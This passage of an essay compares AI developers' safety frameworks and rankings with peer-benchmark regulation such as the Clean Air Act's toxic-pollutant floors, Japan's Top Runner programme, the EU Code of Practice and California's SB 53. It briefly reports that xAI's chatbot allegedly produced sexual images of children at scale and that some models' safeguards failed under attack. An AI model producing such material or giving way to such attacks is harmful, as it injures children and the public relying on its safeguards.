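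The 54% figure may also be too high. Scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores where graders were lenient. Companies with less capable models may also find it easy to make ambitious promises that they don't expect to have to keep.

### How far to trust the scores

The study scores documents, and a company's safety practices can be much better or worse than its document suggests. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish such results. Another company might take excellent precautions and write little about them. The criteria also give credit for having a process whether or not it works, so a company can score points for a capability threshold that is set too high to catch anything.

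The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and set no pass mark. It doesn't show that a company needs 100% to be safe, or that a company scoring 100% would be safe. But a score of about 50% on a criterion means that important gaps remain, so an average of 54% is hard to call adequate by aviation standards.

SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism, but a company still has an advantage if its assessor helped write its framework. Rankings also depend on what evidence the assessor considers. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here because it makes more explicit promises, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

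Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version removes the promise to pause, which would presumably lower the scores, but its new risk reports and outside reviews might offset some of that loss.

### xAI's framework becomes vaguer

A single set of scores can show how far apart companies are but not whether they are converging. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both revisions made the commitments less specific.

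In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted experts and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but now said only that it "may" do so. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of its cyber abilities. xAI lost points for outside testing, emergency procedures and information sharing because of these changes.

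Google DeepMind published a revision in September that made its framework both vaguer and broader. It had defined one threshold partly by whether AI could double the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024, and it replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The new version added coverage of manipulation and more detail on misalignment.

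Most developers already relied on words like "may" and "as appropriate", so xAI was moving toward the industry's usual wording. This looks like convergence on the middle, since xAI gave up promises that were stronger than normal. But there is no evidence that anyone at xAI looked at other frameworks before making the changes. The one prominent piece of peer advice it had received, from the Future of Life Institute in July, was to strengthen its draft to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts.

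xAI still earned some credit for having a framework. The Future of Life Institute listed the framework's publication as progress in the winter edition and gave it a D+, the same grade the draft had received.

### Are the companies catching up with one another?

The *AI Safety Index* is the best available record of change over time, because the Future of Life Institute has graded seven companies in three successive editions. The institute's staff collect evidence on six subjects, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. A panel of outside experts then gives letter grades, which are converted to numbers (an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0). The experts grade against absolute standards, so in principle all the companies could get an A, or all could fail.

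| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Among the top three developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to have been catching up with Anthropic over the year. Their scores rose while Anthropic's barely moved, and the gap between first and third place shrank from 0.88 to 0.65. All of the narrowing came before the winter edition, and both followers slipped a little after it. This resembles the raise-only rule with the leader as the target, although the leader's own grade is only a C+.

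The seven companies as a group did not converge. The standard deviation of their scores, which measures spread, fell from 0.75 to 0.64 and then rose to 0.79. The top three gained an average of 0.15 points over the year, while the other four ended almost exactly where they began, at an average of 0.83, because xAI's fall of 0.58 points offset nearly all of the combined 0.62-point gain at Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek. By summer 2026, the leading group had grades around C, and its lead over the much weaker group had grown slightly.

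Some of this movement probably comes from changes in the grading. The number of indicators went from 33 to 37 over the year, and only four experts sat on both summer panels. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, although it had no safety framework at any point and there's little sign that its practices changed that much. If changes in grading can move a score by half a point, Google DeepMind's gain of 0.25 is not strong evidence of better safety.

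The grades for individual subjects are slightly more informative than the totals. Google DeepMind improved from a C− to a C+ on risk assessment and from a D+ to a C on its framework. OpenAI's gain came largely from one subject, its preparation for extreme risks from future AI, where it rose from an F to a D+. Both companies got worse grades for current harms. Anthropic's total stayed flat because its grade improved for its framework but fell for governance. The framework grades are also hard to compare between the two years, because SaferAI analyzed the frameworks in summer 2025, while the institute's own panel did all the scoring in 2026.

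xAI's fall is too large and too widespread to be only a change of method. The new indicators in 2026 concerned safety incidents and military use, both of which count toward current harms, but xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter edition. Over the year it also dropped from a C− to an F on governance and from a C+ to a D on sharing information. Part of that decline may reflect silence, since xAI didn't return the institute's questionnaire in 2026 for the first time. The reviewers also had serious complaints about what it had done, including reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

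Very small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between winter and summer 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the index's main table, though the grade is still C+ in the document's text.

### Four companies weaken their pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger limits. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Reviewers warned that developers were treating strict safeguards as optional whenever competitors didn't apply them, and that this encourages a race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting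 replacement.

Four leading companies have retreated from the same promise, which is the clearest case of downward convergence in this record. One reviewer blamed Anthropic, saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It may undermine later frameworks, but it can't explain the change that reviewers criticised at OpenAI, which OpenAI made in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

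The companies may have responded to the same pressures instead of to each other. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the dangerous capability is years away. By 2026 the leading developers were all reaching thresholds they had set earlier, so the promise became harder to keep for all of them at about the same time.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames competition and the lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Racing and peer benchmarking both involve responding to rivals, but a racing company responds to their speed and a benchmarking company to their caution. Better information about rivals' safeguards could therefore change what a benchmarking company does but might make no difference to a racing one. The same four companies also dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, and the chance of defence contracts is an obvious reason for each to do so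 without copying anyone.

The law may also have contributed. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that expects such a law has good reason to replace "will" with "may" in its framework, whatever its competitors have written. Developers may also have learned that some of their promises were badly designed, which is how Anthropic explained its own change.

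The SaferAI scores help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. If developers habitually copied one another, the cheap, well-tested governance practices at G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA would probably have spread by now, but mostly they haven't. The companies have moved together on a promise that would be very costly for each of them to keep. That fits shared incentives better than a general habit of imitation, though it would also fit companies that copy their peers only when it saves them money.

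Common pressure can also improve safety practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In the SaferAI study, only G42 and Anthropic had firmly committed to regular outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. If the others now hire auditors, developers will look much more alike in January, mainly because of the deadline rather than imitation.

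Leading developers have also started to talk about pausing together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. All three made this conditional on other well-funded companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. These statements do not change any company's current safeguards, and under their terms, if one company refused to pause, the others could continue too.

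### Do public rankings help?

The best sign that rankings can improve practice is that Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, as the institute had asked. Meta is another possible case. It returned the institute's questionnaire in 2026 after skipping the previous one, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. But there is no group of ungraded companies to compare them with, and both companies also faced new legal requirements in Europe and the United States.

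Some of the points are easy to earn. One indicator is whether a company returns the questionnaire, and the institute's advice to companies concentrates on steps that take "relatively modest effort". Publishing more is useful because it lets outsiders check more, but a company can do it without making any model safer.

The weakest AI companies have mostly not responded to public safety rankings. In the experiments on spam, rankings mainly affected the worst offenders, whereas xAI fell further behind on safety and stopped answering questions. A company can usually cut its spam easily, and being named as a spammer is embarrassing. An AI developer whose customers care mainly about price and ability may not mind an F for safety.

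If Anthropic, the leader, cares mainly about its rank, it has little reason to improve until another company gets closer. Its score has stayed within 0.03 points for three editions. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, yet that summer it still ranked first and its framework received a better grade than before, even as reviewers called on it to reverse the change. It led OpenAI by 0.38 points, so it could have lost a third of a point and still ranked first.

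If Anthropic cares about the grade, a C+ is still a poor result, and the institute says that even the strongest companies are far from adequate. There is no good evidence about which of the two Anthropic's managers pay attention to. A flat score also doesn't prove complacency, since the company may have had to work hard to maintain it as its models became more dangerous.

Newer rankings test how models behave, which a company can't improve by rewriting a policy. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up under attack while those on Google's and xAI's did not, a much worse result for Google than the C it got from the institute. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker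 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst.

These tests suggest that developers' safeguards still differ widely in practice, even if their frameworks look similar. The tests are too recent to show whether the differences are shrinking, and a model that refuses harmful requests could still be dangerous in ways nobody has tested. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, has asked developers to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with what regulators require of nuclear reactors. No ranking measures whether they can do this. Russell says the companies admit that the risk could be one in ten or higher.

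## Rules that tie firms to the best performers

A peer benchmark can be set at the top of an industry instead of the middle. In 1990 the US Congress wrote such a benchmark into the Clean Air Act for factories and power plants that emit toxic chemicals such as benzene and mercury. Congress also required regulators to check later whether matching the best plants had made people safe enough.

### The cleanest 12%

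Congress turned to peer comparison because an absolute standard had achieved very little. From 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was supposed to limit each hazardous air pollutant to a level that protected health with an "ample margin of safety". In two decades it set standards for only seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court later attributed the slow progress to unrealistic deadlines and scientific uncertainty about which substances were dangerous (*Nat Resrc Def Cncl, et al v. EPA*, 2008).

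In 1990 Congress listed 191 substances itself and told EPA to set standards starting from what the cleanest plants were already doing. Regulators call the resulting minimum standards floors. For existing plants, the floor is the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants in the same category, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. For a new plant, the floor is the level achieved by the best-controlled similar plant. EPA ranks plants using questionnaires and other data (EPA, 2015).

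Suppose an industry has 50 plants and the median plant emits 40 grams of a toxic chemical per tonne of product. The best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 grams. Their average is 5, so no existing plant may emit more than 5 grams, and even two of the six best must cut their emissions. A new plant may emit no more than 2 grams. A limit set at the median would let every plant emit 40.

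Even the word "average" caused a dispute. It could refer to the mean of the six plants (5 grams) or the level that all six achieve (10 grams). EPA (1994) chose the first, stricter reading.

EPA can set a limit tighter than the floor if it judges that plants can achieve it, taking cost into account, but it can't use cost to set a weaker one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the limit "shall not be less stringent than the MACT floor" (MACT is maximum achievable control technology).

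EPA estimates that national emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. The floors don't explain the whole drop, because that figure includes cars and trucks, which come under other rules. Power plants, to which EPA applied a floor in 2012, cut their mercury emissions by 86% between 2010 and 2017, but many coal plants also closed in those years because natural gas was cheap. The size of the floors' effect is uncertain because no one can observe what emissions would have been without them.

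### Checking the risk that remains

Eight years after setting a limit this way, EPA must examine the remaining risk to health. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, says EPA first decides whether the risk is acceptable, then whether the limit provides an ample margin of safety. EPA presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to 100 in a million for the most exposed person is acceptable, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. It can consider cost only when deciding on the margin of safety.

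Suppose every plant has matched the industry's best by emitting 5 grams per tonne, but the most exposed neighbour of a plant still has a cancer risk of 300 in a million. That risk is too high, so EPA would have to lower the limit. If risk is proportional to emissions, the new limit would be about 1.7 grams, which is less than any plant now emits. If the risk at 5 grams were only 60 in a million, EPA would consider whether a further cut was worth its cost.

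Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. EPA can set the floor without knowing how dangerous a chemical is, so arguments about risk no longer delay the first cuts. The later review is there in case even the best plants are dangerous. In the five-firm example, it would catch the case where the top firm scores only 50.

The review depends on the quality of the risk estimate, though. In the 2008 case, EPA had decided that nobody near a group of chemical plants faced a risk above 100 in a million, and it left their limits unchanged. It had relied partly on data that an industry association collected from fewer than half of the plants. Environmental groups wanted the risk brought below 1 in a million, but the court sided with EPA. In 2024, after reassessing how strongly the gas ethylene oxide causes cancer, EPA estimated risks well above 100 in a million in the same industry and tightened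 the rules.

EPA has also missed the eight-year deadline for many industries. It must consider new technology at later reviews, but ALL4 notes that it doesn't have to recalculate the floor. If the six best plants halved their emissions next year, the other 44 wouldn't automatically have to follow. The floor therefore mostly moves firms toward the best performers once, rather than each time the best improve.

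### Arguments over cost and data

A floor that ignores cost can be very expensive for old or unusual plants. The best-known dispute was over EPA's 2012 rule for power plants, which the agency estimated would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants themselves came to only $4 million to $6 million, counting those EPA could price. The same equipment would also remove fine particles, a benefit EPA valued at tens of billions of dollars. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate power plants at all. The decision rested on a provision that applies only to power plants, so the floor for other industries remained in force.

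Data caused even more trouble because a plant's emissions vary from one test to the next. EPA therefore adds a margin to make sure that a plant as good as the best can always comply. NACAA (2012), an association of state and local air regulators, complained that EPA was exaggerating this variation in its proposed rules for boilers. In most subcategories, the floor for new boilers was weaker than the floor for existing ones. That makes no sense, because the best boiler can't be dirtier than the average of a group it belongs to.

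Too few measurements can produce this result. Suppose EPA has dozens of tests from the six best plants, so it adds only 2 grams to their average of 5, for a limit of 7. It has only three erratic tests from the single best plant, so it adds 6 grams to that plant's average of 2, for a limit of 8. New plants, which must meet the second limit, could then pollute more than old ones.

The choice of peers mattered too. EPA left some boilers that burned a mixture of fuels out of its search for the best performers, even though its limits applied to them and some were among the cleanest. The D.C. Circuit (2016) held that EPA had to count them.

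By then the boiler dispute had lasted twelve years. EPA issued its first rule in 2004, and a court struck it down in 2007, according to the replacement rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Major Sources* (2011). That is slow, but still much better than seven substances in twenty years.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has applied a similar idea to consumer products since 1999. Its government finds the most energy-efficient model on the market in a category such as air conditioners, allows for some technical progress, and sets a target that all manufacturers must meet several years later. Each manufacturer has to meet the target on average across its sales in the category, so it can keep a few less efficient models.

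According to figures from Japan's economy ministry, air conditioners became 67.8% more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the ministry had expected. An air conditioner in 2004 needed about 40% less electricity for the same cooling. Petrol cars improved by 22.8% between 1995 and 2005, meeting the 2010 target five years early. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, and the ministry's figures don't separate it out.

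The usual objection is that these rules give leading firms a reason to hold back. A company that launches a much better refrigerator helps set a target that its whole range will later have to meet, so it may delay the launch until the government has finished measuring. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Direct evidence is scarce because companies rarely disclose the designs they have shelved.

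Holding back is risky in a competitive market, because a rival may launch a better refrigerator first and take the sales. A leader may even welcome a strict target if its competitors will find it harder to meet. The objection is stronger where only a few firms lead and customers can't see the improvement, which describes the protection of AI models' weights quite well. In the pollution example, averaging also weakens the incentive to hold back. If the plant that emits 5 grams cut its emissions to 2, the floor would fall only from 5 to 4.5.

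### "State of the art" in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

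Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and keep it that way, with a review at least every twelve months. The glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice," and best practice as whatever developers themselves accept as the best way of assessing and reducing risk.

A framework built this way can therefore set a target above what any firm in the industry currently does. For example, if a university shows that a new test finds dangerous abilities that all the companies' tests miss, that test could become the state of the art before any company uses it.

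The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to test their models, work out how harm could happen and estimate how likely it is. But their safeguards against misuse only have to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. This division is reasonable, because a developer that has measured a risk with the best tools and found it small shouldn't have to buy the most expensive safeguard.

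But the Code depends heavily on the word "acceptable", and here it is much weaker than the Clean Air Act because each developer writes its own criteria. The developer must define measurable levels of capability, justify why they keep risk acceptable and include a safety margin. It may proceed only if its model meets these criteria. The test is absolute in form, but EPA works from a public figure of 100 in a million, while an AI developer can describe a risk as "moderate" and argue that this is acceptable.

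METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows that a well-structured framework may still be inadequate. METR based it mainly on the Code's provisions but warned readers that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Nobody has settled who decides what the state of the art is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers can't decide alone, because the state of the art would then revert to best practice. Under its proposal, anyone could submit a method, and the method would pass if it were technically feasible, proportionate and open to independent checking. The EU's AI Office would keep a register of the methods that pass. A register would make the duty far easier to enforce, because a developer could no longer claim that its own practice was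 the state of the art.

### Can a rival's weakness excuse a developer?

The Code lets a developer skip some work, such as outside testing and publishing a summary of its risk report, on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and must not create a materially greater risk.

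This comparison between models differs from the competitor clauses in companies' frameworks because a dangerous model can't serve as the reference. The reference must have been found acceptable in a full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model in detail. The Code assumes developers have this knowledge of their own models and of any others for which they have everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights, so a competitor's closed model will almost never qualify.

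The exemption for older models is a weak point, since some of them may never have had a full assessment. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about could also occur if a developer uses each new model as the reference for the next. Each model would need a full assessment before becoming a reference, which should detect any gradual increase in risk if the developer's criteria are sound. A fixed baseline is safer. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI compares how much a model helps novices make biological weapons with how much the tools available in 2021 would help them, so a rival's latest release can't change the baseline.

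The Code's security rules have one exemption that depends on other companies. A developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. For example, a developer whose model has a capability score of 80 is exempt once someone publishes the weights of an 85-point model. The developer isn't exempt just because a rival keeps a 90-point model on badly protected servers.

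So a developer can be excused for weaker security because of a competitor's open release, but not because of a competitor's poor security. The reasoning is fairly strong, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he can download. It gets weaker if the stolen model is worse overall but better at, say, designing pathogens, and the Code doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. The exemption covers only security, so a developer must still have safeguards against misuse, however many unprotected models are available.

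### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions about safety duties for developers of the most capable models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler sees them as a sign that the period of friendly cooperation is over.

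*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response. There seems to have been no fine so far, and no official ruling on whether any company's framework is state-of-the-art.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It provides a detailed checklist and compares the rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries. These older industries are a useful alternative to a weak peer group, since they have much more experience than AI developers in assigning responsibility for risk.

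Checking what companies report is harder. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk describes an open letter, backed by Stuart Russell among others, which warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide partly for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions.

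### California asks for a description

California's *SB 53*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". These developers train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

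This duty requires a developer to explain its approach to standards, but the law doesn't name a standard it must meet or a level of risk it must stay below. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes the law as a deliberate move away from regulating how developers operate and towards transparency and reporting. The law does set some minimum duties, though none specifies how safe a model must be. A developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and must send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state.

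The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also suggests a lower standard than the EU's "state of the art", because a practice that only one company follows isn't a consensus, however good it is.

OpenAI wrote one document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of both SB 53 and the EU Code. The company names the NIST framework, ISO 42001 and METR's original proposal for safety policies as influences, and says its security programme aligns with four other ISO standards. It also cites "industry best practices" as an influence but doesn't list them there.

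The penalties are also modest. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Assembly analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. California doesn't appear to have announced any penalties under the law. State officials can recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model", according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Those changes would affect who has to comply but wouldn't make the safety requirements stricter.

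### Would a floor like EPA's work for AI?

If the Clean Air Act's formula for groups of fewer than 30 companies were applied to the twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI scored, the floor would be the average of the best five, or 26.4%. Ten of the twelve companies would have to improve, and a new developer would have to match Anthropic's 34%. That would be a real gain on the median of 18%, but SaferAI scored documents, so companies could meet the floor by writing better ones without changing their practices.

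The EPA can measure a chimney's emissions, and a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but regulators have no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. They could start with what they can measure, such as how long skilled attackers need to break a model's safeguards, and require every developer to match the best results. Such a rule would leave out dangers that nobody knows how to test for, but developers couldn't satisfy it with paperwork.

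Firms also have to report their measurements honestly. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had falsified fuel economy figures for 625,000 small cars in Japan, where cars come under the Top Runner programme. Nissan, which sold many of the cars under its own name, found the discrepancy when it ran its own tests. A false figure from the supposed leader does extra damage under a rule like this, because honest companies then have to chase a result that nobody has achieved. An AI developer can rarely test a competitor's safeguards as thoroughly as Nissan tested those cars, so regulators or independent evaluators would have to do it.

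Even with perfect measurements, the best developer may not be good enough. Under the EU Code, a developer that can't make a model's risk acceptable with the methods available must not release it, regardless of what its competitors are selling. The Commission has not yet shown what it would do about a developer that followed the state of the art but wrongly declared its own risk acceptable.
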